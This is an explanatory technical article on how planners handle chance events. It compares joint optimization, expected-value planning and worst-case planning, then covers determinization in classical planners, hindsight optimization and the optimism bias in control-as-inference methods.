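# Planning over noise the planner cannot control

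## What a planner chooses and what chance decides

A model-based planner is a program that predicts the results of different actions and picks the action whose predicted result scores best. Chess programs, self-driving cars and the controllers of chemical plants work this way. The planner's model takes the current situation and an action and predicts the next situation. In most real problems, the next situation also depends on things the planner does not control, such as the weather, other people or a roll of dice. The planner needs a rule for dealing with these, and a bad rule can make it treat lucky outcomes as if it could choose them.

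Control engineers write the model as

$$x' = f(x, u, w)$$

where $x$ is the present state, $x'$ is the next state, $u$ is the control input (the action) and $w$ is the disturbance, or "noise" in everyday speech. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this notation with a time index added, and treats $w$ as a random quantity whose probabilities may depend on the current state and action. Of the three quantities the agent sets only $u$. It inherits $x$ from whatever happened before, and chance or somebody else supplies $w$. In a house with a solar panel and a battery, $x$ is the charge in the battery, $u$ is the rate at which the controller charges or drains it, and $w$ is the sunshine and the household's demand over the next hour.

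An agent's choice of $u$ can shift the odds of $w$, but the agent cannot set $w$ itself. For example, a driver on an icy road chooses the speed, and slowing down makes a skid less likely, but whether the tyres slip still depends on chance.

Model predictive control (MPC) is a standard way of using such a model on a running machine. The controller measures the state, computes the best sequence of inputs over a short horizon, applies only the first input, then measures again and repeats. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, trace the method to the chemical industry of the 1970s, where processes moved slowly enough for the computers of the day to keep up. Each sequence is an open-loop plan, meaning that it does not react to later observations, so the feedback comes from constant replanning. The basic version in their textbook has no $w$ in the model,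 and the controller corrects for disturbances once they appear in the next measurement. This works well for a drone that a gust pushes slightly off course, but it is much less useful for a decision that nobody can reverse.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model as a learned probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and the action. The state is often latent, meaning that no sensor measures it directly and the model infers it from past observations and actions. Many learned models also contain a latent variable whose value determines which of several futures follows, for instance whether the car ahead brakes or drives on. That variable serves as $w$, even if nothing in the network labels it as a disturbance.

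### One gamble under three rules

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.6. Let $u$ be the agent's choice, $w$ be whether the gamble wins, and $r(u, w)$ be the reward.

Joint optimization searches over actions and disturbances together for the best result:

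$$\max_{u,\,w}\; r(u, w)$$

The best pair is "gamble" and "win", with a score of 3, so the planner gambles and predicts a payoff of 3. But its average payoff is 0.6, which is less than the payoff of the safe action, and it gets nothing four times out of five.

Expected-value planning scores each action by its average payoff over the possible disturbances, and only then takes the best:

$$\max_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{w}\,[\,r(u, w)\,]$$

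The safe action scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.6, so the planner chooses the safe action. Bertsekas gives the version for many steps, the Bellman equation. He counts costs instead of payoffs, so at each state the agent chooses $u$ to minimize the expected value, over the chance variable $w$, of the immediate cost plus the discounted best achievable cost from the next state onward. The only error in joint optimization is that it minimizes over $w$ too, instead of taking the expectation.

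Worst-case planning scores each action by its result under the most harmful disturbance that the model allows:

$$\max_{u}\; \min_{w}\; r(u, w)$$

The gamble now scores 0 and the planner again plays safe.

Pessimism does not solve the problem. If the probability of winning rises to 0.9, the gamble is worth 2.7, but worst-case planning still rejects it because losing remains possible.

| Rule | Gamble's score at 0.2 | Choice | Gamble's score at 0.9 | Choice |
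|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimization | 3 | gamble | 3 | gamble |
| Expected value | 0.6 | safe | 2.7 | gamble |
| Worst case | 0 | safe | 0 | safe |

The expected-value planner switches to the gamble when the probability of winning passes one third. Joint optimization gambles at any probability above zero, and worst-case planning refuses at any probability below one, so between those endpoints the probability doesn't affect either planner's choice. At 0.9, joint optimization makes the right choice but predicts 3 for a gamble worth 2.7, an error that can't be detected from its choices alone.

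Each of the two extreme rules has its uses. When a model gives a range of possible disturbances without probabilities, the planner cannot take an average, and Bertsekas points to minimax methods, which plan for the worst case. The opposite rule lets the planner choose an action's outcome along with the action, which *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) describes as a standard way to make a robot explore optimistically. According to the paper, this produces bad policies when the useful outcome is unlikely, as in the gamble at 0.2.

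Certainty equivalence, a popular shortcut, replaces $w$ with one fixed nominal value and plans as if nothing were random. If the nominal value is the more likely outcome, the shortcut scores the gamble at 0 when the probability of winning is 0.2 and at 3 when it is 0.9, and the choice is right both times. At 0.4 the choice is wrong, because the shortcut still scores the gamble at 0 when it is worth 1.2. Bertsekas calls the pure form "somewhat flawed" and recommends keeping the next disturbance random while fixing the later ones, which saves most of the computation at what often seems a small loss in performance. The shortcut can badly overvalue or undervalue a gamble, but because the nominal value is fixed, the search cannot choose whichever value makes a plan look best.

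### Deciding before the outcome is known

When decisions follow one another, later ones can respond to earlier luck. Non-anticipativity is the rule that a decision may depend only on what the agent has observed by the time it decides. *Multi-timescale Stochastic Programming with Applications in Power Systems* (2025) treats it as a key requirement of planning under uncertainty. *Optimization of a domestic microgrid equipped with solar panel and battery* (2022) expresses it through a policy, a function that takes the disturbances so far and returns the next action. The controller in the solar house may charge the battery less at noon because the morning was bright, but it can take the evening's sunshine into account only through a forecast it already has. Conventions differ on whether the decision at step $t$ comes before or after the disturbance with the same number, but under either convention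 the decision can depend only on disturbances that have already been observed.

The gamble shows how much breaking the rule can inflate a planner's estimate. An agent that has to choose before seeing $w$ can average at most 1. A planner that could see $w$ first would gamble only when the gamble was going to win and play safe otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. A hindsight planner would report this value, because it solves each sampled future as if it knew that future in advance. Joint optimization reports 3 because it chooses $w$ as well as the action.

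For problems with many steps, engineers often enforce the rule with a scenario tree, which branches into possible futures. Decisions in two branches may differ only after an observation distinguishes those branches.

### The illusion of control

The usual name for misplaced confidence about chance events is the illusion of control, a term from psychology. Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975) defined it as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets, each with a picture of a football player. Twenty-seven of them chose their ticket, and the experimenter handed tickets to another 26. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy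 the tickets back. Those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96.

The finding has held up poorly. Clark and Wohl recount that a team in Quebec struggled early on to reproduce Langer's effects with coins and dice. *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, questions how robust the effect is, citing four replication experiments from 1995. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran the largest test, with 17 experiments and 10,825 participants, and registered their plans in advance. Choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. They also note that people may ask a high price because they like the player on the card they picked, or dread selling a ticket that then wins, rather than because they think their odds are better. In the few experiments where choosers rated their option more highly, they had believed in it before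 they chose it.

In a follow-up, *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, Monson, James and colleagues (2024) told 3,064 people that three boxes were equally likely to hold a $1 prize, then asked them for the odds for each box. Of those who had picked a box, 22.0% gave unequal odds, compared with 22.2% of those who received one at random. Scores on a superstition questionnaire did predict the mistake. Clark and Wohl accept that choosing alone changes little, but reply that it was only ever one of several things that contribute to a belief that a game involves more than chance. Langer's companion result from the same year, that people who win early in a game of pure chance tend to overrate their ability to predict it, has held up better. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a record of replication attempts, lists a successful online replication with a smaller effect.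 People do hold false beliefs about chance, but it is doubtful that choosing causes them.

None of this is evidence about whether planners make the corresponding mistake. For a planner, the phrase describes a computation rather than a feeling, and anyone with access to the code can check whether it searches over $w$.

A planner can be optimistic about which actions it will take or about how those actions will turn out. Broekens and Baarslag (2014), in *Optimistic Risk Perception in the Temporal Difference error*, separated the two by simulating agents that learn by trial and error how much each situation is worth. One group averaged over the actions they had been taking and over the outcomes. A second group, the action optimists, assumed they would take the best available action and averaged only over its outcomes. A third group, the outcome optimists, assumed both the best action and its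 best outcome. Every agent could choose between a certain reward of 0.2 and a gamble that gave 0.8 with probability 0.1 and lost 0.2 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1. With 5,000 agents in each condition, only the outcome optimists took up gambling.

Action optimism is harmless here because an agent that assumes it will make good decisions later can go on to make them. Standard reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, relies on this assumption to find the best policy. But an agent that assumes it will have good luck later cannot make that luck happen. Broekens and Baarslag offer their simulation as an explanation of human gambling disorder, but they tested no human gamblers, so it is better evidence about algorithms than about people.

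The phrase "illusion of control" can also name a different computation. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) studies how well a robot could infer people's preferences from biased behaviour, and models several biases by changing a planner's probabilities while leaving the rewards alone. For the illusion of control, it raises every probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results to sum to one. With $n = 2$, the 0.2 chance of winning falls to about 0.06, so the gamble looks worse than it is. As $n$ grows, the planner comes to treat the most likely outcome as certain, whether that outcome is good or bad.

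Their formula for optimism comes much closer to joint optimization. It multiplies each probability by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the value of the outcome and $\omega$ is the strength of the bias, and then rescales. At $\omega = 0$ this is ordinary expected-value planning. The gamble at 0.2 overtakes the safe action once $\omega$ passes about 0.23, and at $\omega = 1$ it scores 2.5. As $\omega$ grows without limit, the score approaches 3 and the planner becomes a joint optimizer. Large negative values of $\omega$ lead to worst-case planning. Varying $\omega$ therefore produces all three rules, and intermediate values produce a planner that is only somewhat too optimistic. Broekens and Baarslag tried a similar intermediate weighting. Their agents did not come to prefer the standard gamble, but they slowly started gambling when the rare win was far enough above the frequent loss.

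### A wrong objective and a wrong model

In the example, the joint optimizer's model is perfect and includes the correct probability, 0.2. The planner gambles anyway because its search doesn't use that number, so more data wouldn't help. Conditioning on success can cause the same error. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) notes that a planner which infers its actions by assuming it reaches the goal can end up assuming good outcomes whatever it does.

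Suppose an expected-value planner's model puts the chance of winning at 0.5 when the true chance is 0.2. The planner scores the gamble at 1.5, takes it, and collects 0.6 on average. This is the same choice and the same poor result as before, but here the error is in the estimated probability rather than the decision rule, so better data would fix it.

Planners that search hard are good at finding such wrong numbers. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) attributes this to the search repeatedly returning to action sequences that the learned model overrates, which can happen with any optimizer. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, executing the plan after each round of search. In seven of the thirteen, longer planning made the model more confident but the plan worse, and the final plan failed on 14% to 68%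 of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

Both faults produce plans that do worse than predicted, so a researcher cannot tell from a bad result alone which one is present. In a simulator, the researcher can replace the learned model with the true dynamics and run the planner again. Any overprediction that remains comes from the objective. Outside a simulator, an easier check is to fix the chosen action and have the model draw $w$ at random many times. For the gamble at 0.2, a thousand draws from a correct model give about 200 wins, as do a thousand real gambles. If the planner nevertheless predicted 3, the fault is in the search. If the model's draws give 500 wins, the fault is in the model. A planner can have both faults, in which case repairing the model will not stop it from choosing favorable values of $w$.

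## Classical planners that choose the outcomes of their own actions

A classical planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal, assuming that every action has exactly one result. Such planners are fast, so researchers have often wanted to use them on problems that involve chance. To do this, they first rewrite the problem to remove the randomness, which they call determinization. One common method lets the planner choose each action's outcome along with the action, which is the simplest form of joint optimization.

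### How an outcome becomes an action

Boxworld is a delivery problem from the 2004 International Planning Competition, the first to include a track for problems involving chance. Younes, Littman and colleagues give its rules in *The First Probabilistic Track of IPC*. A truck that sets out for a city arrives with probability 0.8. Otherwise it gets lost and ends up in one of three other cities, each with probability about 0.07.

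All-outcomes determinization replaces this action with four. Each has the same preconditions as the original and a single certain effect. The first takes the truck to the intended city, and the other three each take it to one of the cities where it might end up if it gets lost. The determinization drops the probabilities, and the classical planner looks for the shortest sequence of these new actions that delivers the boxes. A lookup table links each new action to the original one, so if the plan contains "drive to A and end up in C", the truck receives the order to drive to A.

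Each new action is a pair $(u, w)$ of an action and a disturbance, and the planner searches over sequences of these pairs. For example, a box has to go to C, and the proper route takes three drives. If a truck heading for A sometimes gets lost and ends up in C, the shortest plan is to head for A and end up in C, which works about once in fifteen tries.

Single-outcome determinization keeps only one outcome of each action, usually the most probable. This is a form of certainty equivalence, a shortcut that replaces the disturbance with a fixed value. In the resulting model, the truck always arrives where it was going, so the planner can't choose a lucky detour, but it also can't foresee any of the discarded outcomes.

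### FF-Replan and the 2004 competition

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program built around a fast classical planner named FF. The program determinizes the problem once, runs FF to get a plan and starts to execute it. After each action, it compares the actual state with the predicted one and, if they differ, runs FF again from the actual state.

This program won the 2004 competition, although most of its rivals reasoned explicitly about probabilities. The winning version used only the most probable outcome of each action. The all-outcomes version came later, and Yoon and colleagues ran it on the 2004 problems for their paper.

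Each planner had 30 attempts at every problem, with 15 minutes for all 30. Fourteen of the 20 problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. The winning version succeeded on all 30 attempts in 12 of those 14 problems, and the all-outcomes version did so in all 14. A dropped block can be picked up again and a lost truck can drive back, so a wrong prediction added only a few extra steps. The intended outcome was also the most probable one. Under these conditions, a planner gains little from reasoning about failure in advance. FF's speed also let it handle problems too large for many of its rivals.

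Choosing outcomes can even be the better approach, as it was in a problem about air travel. Boarding takes a random amount of time, represented by an action that completes the boarding with probability 1/20 and otherwise changes nothing. The most probable outcome is that nothing happens, so the single-outcome version couldn't find a plan and failed all 30 attempts. The all-outcomes version planned for boarding to finish on the first try, tried again whenever it didn't, and succeeded in all 30 attempts. Its prediction was far too optimistic, since boarding takes 20 tries on average, but its choice of action was correct. Younes and colleagues concede that the problem was too easy because they forgot to penalize each try.

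In tests on the 2006 competition's problems, the all-outcomes version succeeded more often than the official winner in eight of nine domains. Five of the nine contained dead ends, states from which no sequence of actions can reach the goal. Yoon and colleagues investigated why their program had succeeded despite the dead ends, and found that many of the problems did not require it to avoid the risky actions. They concluded that the competitions had not been a demanding test of planning under uncertainty, and suggested using a replanner to help design problems that replanners would fail to solve.

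### When replanning comes too late

The organizers of the 2004 competition had already included a few such problems. In Tireworld, a car gets a flat tyre with probability 0.15 on every move, and a car with a flat and no spare is stuck permanently. The shortest route to the destination takes nine moves and passes no spares, so the car completes it with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. A longer route passes several spares, and the best strategy on it succeeds with probability 0.57. A replanner takes the short route because it plans as if no tyre will go flat, which makes spares useless. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 attempts, a success rate of 0.23.

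In Exploding Blocksworld, each block has a 30% chance of exploding when the planner puts it down, which destroys whatever is underneath. A block can explode only once. The usual way to rebuild a stack starts by putting all the blocks on the table, but after seven blocks there is a 92% chance that the table has been destroyed. A careful planner first sets off the dangerous blocks on top of blocks it doesn't need, and succeeds with probability 0.49. The two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 attempts. No other planner succeeded at all, including those that reasoned about probabilities.

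*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiebaux, 2007) tries to define "probabilistically interesting" problems, on which replanning loses something important. According to a blog post that summarizes the paper's conditions, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), there must be more than one path to the goal, and the planner's choices must affect which path it takes. There must also be a dead end that the planner can make less likely by choosing a different action, and both the safer and the riskier action must be able to lead to the goal. If every route is equally dangerous, foresight doesn't help, and if the dangerous action never leads to the goal, even a determinized planner has no reason to take it.

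In their simplest example, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Single-outcome determinization keeps only the successful climb, because it is the more probable outcome. All-outcomes determinization also keeps the fall, but as a separate action that does not help the planner reach the goal. In both cases the shortest plan is to climb down without the ladder, and replanning cannot recover from a fatal fall.

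Dead ends matter most if the only aim is to reach the goal eventually. If time or effort counts, replanning can be wasteful even when every mistake is reversible. *POrTAL* (2025) gives the example of a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. The best plan is to check the table on the way to the desk. FF-Replan will generally go to the desk first and come back to the table if the cup isn't there.

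### Charging for unlikely outcomes

The more improbable outcomes a model includes, the more unreliable plans an all-outcomes planner can choose from. *Planning with Noisy Probabilistic Relational Rules* (2014) tested FF-Replan with rules learned from experience. One rule had an unlikely side effect that would put a ball on the table, and FF-Replan could use it to place the ball, even though this would often fail. Keeping only the most probable outcome didn't solve the problem. The learned rules often gave two or three outcomes similar probabilities, so there was little reason to keep one and drop the others. Sometimes the rules also split the expected result into several improbable variants that differed only in irrelevant details.

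A natural repair is to keep all the outcomes but make the planner pay for unlikely ones. If an outcome has probability $p$, the corresponding action costs $-\log p$. A certain outcome is free, and the cost rises as the outcome becomes less likely. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the total cost of a plan is

$$-\log p_1 - \log p_2 - \dots - \log p_n = -\log(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)$$

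when the chance of each outcome depends only on the current state and action. The cheapest plan is therefore the one whose chosen outcomes are most likely to occur together. On the roof, the solitary climb costs $-\log 0.6$, or about 0.51 with natural logarithms, and calling for help costs nothing, so the planner calls for help.

The repair also works on Towers of Hanoise, a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which a dropped disk is lost forever. The planner can move disks singly or in pairs, and the risk of each kind of move changes once the largest disk has moved. Moving pairs throughout takes the fewest steps but succeeds with probability 0.37, while moving single disks first and then switching to pairs succeeds with probability 0.62, the highest possible. Because any dropped disk ends the attempt, each plan can succeed in only one way, so the plan with the most likely successful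 history is also the best plan.

The same repair fails in Tireworld because the $-\log p$ cost counts only the most likely history on each route. Every successful journey takes at least nine moves, and no outcome of a move has a probability above 0.85, so no successful history can have a probability above 0.23. Driving the short route without a flat reaches that limit, so the planner takes that route. The route past the spares is better because the car can reach the goal with no flat, with a flat on the fifth move, with one on the sixth, and so on. Each of these histories is less likely than driving the short route without a flat, but together they are much more likely.

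*Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* calls the plan that these costs produce an optimal open-loop plan. That explains the failure in Tireworld, where the best strategy depends on the driver reacting to what happens, by changing a tyre if one goes flat.

The costs also don't reflect how much each result is worth. In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble for 3, a 0.4 chance of winning makes the gamble worth 1.2 on average, but a planner that looks only for the most likely success still takes the sure reward.

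### Planning in hindsight

Another approach, hindsight optimization, takes the choice of outcomes away from the planner. A program draws a random future, which fixes how every action would turn out at every step, and a classical planner finds the best plan for that future. The program repeats this for many random futures, so lucky outcomes appear only in proportion to their probability.

Yoon and colleagues proposed this in 2007 as an improvement on FF-Replan. In their first sketch, the program would execute whichever first action appeared in the most plans. On the roof, it would still choose to climb alone, because that is the shortest plan in the 60% of sampled futures where it succeeds. Scoring each action separately avoids this mistake, because calling for help succeeds in every future.

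*Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern, Givan and Kambhampati, 2008) describes a planner that evaluates the states each available action can lead to. It outperformed FF-Replan and several other probabilistic planners on many problems. Its main drawback was the computation needed to solve a new planning problem for every sampled future, which later researchers reduced by skipping useless actions and reusing old plans.

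Hindsight optimization has another fault that more computing can't fix. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 1 or give up 0.1 to enter a hall with two doors. A prize of 2 lies behind one of them, chosen at random, and the agent may open only one. The planner plans for each sampled future using the prize's location in that future, so it always enters the hall, opens the right door and collects 1.9. The average over all futures is also 1.9, so the planner chooses the hall over the safe reward. But a real agent has to guess and finds the prize half the time, so the hall is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9, less than the safe reward.

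The sampled futures have the right probabilities, with the prize behind each door half the time. The error comes from letting the choice of door depend on the prize's location, which the agent hasn't observed. This breaks non-anticipativity. Drawing more futures only makes the estimate of 1.9 more precise. With ten doors, the hall's true value would be 0.1, but the hindsight planner would still estimate it at 1.9.

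If a sign in the hall shows which door is right, the hall's true value rises by 1, to 1.9. A hindsight planner gives the hall the same value with or without the sign, so it would skip reading the sign if doing so carried any penalty. This makes the method especially unsuitable for problems where the agent should gather information before it acts.

The values that the three kinds of planner assign always fall in the same order. If $\pi$ is a policy, which can react only to what the agent has observed, $a$ is a sequence of actions and $R$ is the return, then

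$$\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_w[R(\pi,w)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w\!\left[\max_a R(a,w)\right] \;\le\; \max_{a,\,w} R(a,w)$$

The left side is the most the agent can achieve on average, the middle is the hindsight estimate, and the right side is what an all-outcomes planner predicts if its outcomes carry no extra penalty. In the two-door problem the three values are 1, 1.9 and 1.9. The first is 1 because the agent can do no better on average than take the safe reward.

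An agent can replan without making this mistake. In *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains*, Dearden and Boutilier (1994) also have their agent act, observe the result and plan again from there. But their search takes the best value over actions and a probability-weighted average over outcomes, so it would value the hall at 0.9. Considering every outcome makes the search larger. With $m$ actions and $b$ possible outcomes for each, looking ahead $d$ steps takes on the order of $(mb)^d$ operations. Dearden and Boutilier keep this manageable by stopping at a fixed depth and estimating the value of what lies beyond it.

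### Optimism on purpose

Some recent robot planners deliberately let the search choose outcomes, but keep this separate from the decision about what to do. The 2024 paper *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* presents one such planner, TAMPURA. Task and motion planning combines choosing steps, such as opening a drawer and then picking up a cup, with calculating the movements that carry them out. Engineers specify what each of the robot's skills requires and its possible results, but not how likely each result is. Finding these likelihoods requires slow simulations, and simulating every skill in every situation would take far too long.

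TAMPURA uses all-outcomes determinization to decide what to simulate. A classical planner finds sequences of skills that would reach the goal if each skill had the outcome the planner chose. TAMPURA then simulates steps from these plans, starting with those whose results are most uncertain, and counts how often the chosen outcome occurs. It uses the counts to set a cost for each outcome, based on an optimistic estimate of its probability. If an outcome repeatedly fails to occur in simulation, its cost rises and the classical planner switches to other plans. The robot hasn't moved yet, so relying on an unlikely outcome at this stage wastes only computing time.

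A different algorithm then chooses the robot's next action by averaging over the possible outcomes, weighted by their learned probabilities. To test how much this second step matters, the researchers kept the learning method the same and changed the decision rule. The table gives the average discounted return over 20 runs.

| Task | Average over outcomes | Choose outcomes at a cost | Assume the likeliest observation |
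|---|---|---|---|
| Sort objects despite unreliable recognition | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Stack objects in uncertain positions | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Find and pick up a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Hit a puck with unknown friction | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Carry blocks while unsure of its own location | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The rule made no clear difference in the stacking task, where the robot could recover from most failures. But averaging scored about twice as high in the search for a hidden object and in the puck task. When the researchers removed the learning and gave every possible outcome the same probability, averaging scored zero in the stacking and puck tasks.

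In *Seeing is Believing*, Zhao, McClinton and colleagues (2025) let the planner choose what the robot will see. Their robot has to throw away empty cups but can't tell from a distance which are empty. The program splits looking into a cup into two actions, one that finds it empty and one that finds it full, and the planner selects whichever suits its plan. When the robot looks, it uses a model that answers questions about images to interpret what the camera shows, and it replans if the result differs from the one the planner chose.

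This kind of optimism does little harm because looking into a cup doesn't change what is inside. The planner's model also assumes that observations are always correct and that the robot never loses information, so the robot learns something even when it doesn't see what the planner hoped it would. In ten simulated runs per task, the system succeeded in 80% of runs at clearing out a drawer and 70% at finding empty boxes by weighing them, compared with 10% and 0% for the best alternative. The alternatives used language or vision models to choose actions and did not plan explicitly around what the robot didn't know, so the comparison is better evidence for planning to gather information than for optimism in particular.

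A planner that assumes it will get the most probable observation can have no reason to begin a search. If a lost object could be in any of ten places, the most probable result of looking in each one is to find nothing. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (2026) points out that a planner which assumes this result never expects to find the object. The paper's own planner instead assumes the most likely state of the world and predicts what the robot would see in that state. This gives the robot a reason to look in the most likely place, even though the object is probably somewhere else.

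Planners need to limit their optimism more tightly when actions are physical. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning-Based Skill Insertions for Task and Motion Planning* (2025) assumes the most favourable result for each uncertain skill, then inserts an observation after it and adjusts the next movement to what the robot sees. This works only if the real result is close enough to the assumed one that the robot can still reach the object. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) notes that determinized planners more generally assume that some outcomes are much likelier than others and are enough on their own to reach the goal. The paper's own planner instead produces a branching set of movements that covers every contingency in its model.

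A determinized problem can also yield conclusions that hold whichever outcomes occur. *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) uses one to find landmarks, conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point, such as having a key before opening a locked door. In the all-outcomes version, the planner can choose any outcome that could occur, so every way of reaching the goal in the real problem is also a plan there. Any landmark in that version is therefore a landmark in the real problem. The paper proves that the order of the landmarks carries over too, and uses the landmarks to guide a search that samples outcomes according to their real probabilities.

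## How treating control as inference makes good luck look likely

A determinized planner relies on luck because its search can select lucky outcomes. A planner that uses control as inference can rely on luck without searching for it. It assumes that it will succeed, then infers which actions and outcomes probably led to that success. When every action has a certain result, this produces the same plan as choosing the actions with the best result. When chance affects the result, however, success is evidence of good luck as well as good decisions, so the planner acts as if good luck were likely.

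Several groups developed versions of control as inference, and Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) brought them together. The approach appeals mainly because it lets researchers apply the many existing probabilistic inference algorithms to decisions.

### Assuming success

Levine adds a variable $O_t$ to each time step, which equals 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 if it wasn't. Its probability depends on the reward:

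$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\!\big(r(s_t, a_t)/\alpha\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action and $\alpha$ is the temperature, which sets how much differences in reward matter. The rewards must be zero or negative because a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing the plan. "Optimal" is a loose name, since even a bad step has some chance of counting as optimal.

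The program then assumes that every step was optimal. If all actions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$, meaning a sequence of states and actions:

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \;\propto\; \Big[p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\exp\!\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)/\alpha\Big)$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that these actions lead to these states, and the exponential gives more weight to trajectories with higher rewards. A trajectory can earn a high reward through good actions or lucky outcomes, and the exponential increases its weight equally in either case.

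In the earlier example, an agent chooses between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. If the temperature is 1 and we subtract 3 from each reward, a win counts as optimal with probability 1, a loss with probability $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, and the safe action with probability $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. The gamble as a whole is optimal with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, which is higher than the safe action's 0.14. Most of that 0.24 comes from winning, so an agent that assumes it gambled and did well infers that it won with probability 0.2/0.24, or about 0.83, even though the true chance of winning is 0.2.

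### How the odds change

The same thing happens at every step of a longer problem. Let $\beta(s')$ be the probability that everything from the next state $s'$ onward is optimal. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(s' \mid s, a, O) = \frac{p(s' \mid s, a)\,\beta(s')}{\sum_{s''} p(s'' \mid s, a)\,\beta(s'')}$$

These are the posterior dynamics, the probabilities of the next state once the program has assumed success. They shift probability from states with poor prospects to states with good ones. If only one next state is possible, the fraction equals 1 and nothing changes, so the method is exact when there is no randomness.

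To find the value of an action, the program works backward from the last step. The chance that an action and everything after it are optimal is

$$\beta(s,a) = \exp\!\big(r(s,a)/\alpha\big)\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\beta(s')$$

Taking logarithms and multiplying by $\alpha$ turns these probabilities back into units of reward. With $Q = \alpha\log\beta(s,a)$ and $V = \alpha\log\beta(s')$,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp(V(s')/\alpha)\big]$$

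An expected-value planner would use $r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$. Inference instead averages probabilities of being optimal, which grow exponentially with reward. This gives the best outcomes extra weight in the average, and taking the logarithm afterwards doesn't remove it. Levine notes that one very valuable outcome can dominate the result even when terrible outcomes are likely, so the agent seeks out risk.

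In the original units of reward, the gamble scores $\log(0.2e^3 + 0.8)$, or about 1.57, at temperature 1, and the safe action scores 1. At temperature 10, the gamble scores $10\log(0.2e^{0.3} + 0.8)$, or about 0.68, so the safe action wins. The ranking switches at a temperature of about 2.24. The gamble's score approaches 3, the value that joint optimization gives it, as the temperature approaches zero, and falls toward the true average of 0.6 as the temperature rises.

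The logarithm also has an interpretation as a price. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, use the identity

$$\alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{V/\alpha}\big] = \max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{q}[V] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\Big\}$$

where $p$ is the true distribution of outcomes, $q$ is any other distribution, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The agent in effect chooses its own odds and pays for moving them away from the truth. In the gamble, raising the chance of winning to 0.83 increases the average payoff from 0.6 to 2.50 and costs 0.93, which leaves 1.57. The classical planners that charge $-\log p$ for an outcome make a cruder version of the same trade, because they have to choose a single outcome outright. They would value the win at 3 − 1.61 = 1.39.

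This distortion doesn't always change the decision. If every action leads either to the same reward or to nothing, the action most likely to win still scores highest, although the agent overestimates its chance of winning. Decisions go wrong when a large but unlikely reward competes with a smaller, safer one, or when a shortcut risks disaster.

*Bayesian Inference Approach for Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Arriojas, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second case with a walk past a row of traps. The penalty is 1 for each move and 5 for stepping into a trap, and on some squares the wind pushes the walker left or down, each with probability 0.35. An agent that uses exact inference underestimates how often the wind will blow it into a trap. Arriojas and colleagues call this the optimistic agent problem.

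### Keeping the true odds

Levine's repair allows inference to change the agent's actions but not the dynamics. It uses variational inference, which replaces a distribution with the closest one of a simpler or more restricted form. Here the restricted form is

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The true dynamics stay in place, and only the policy $\pi$ can vary. When Levine measures the distance between this distribution and the original one, the dynamics appear in both and cancel. What remains is to find the policy that maximizes

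$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

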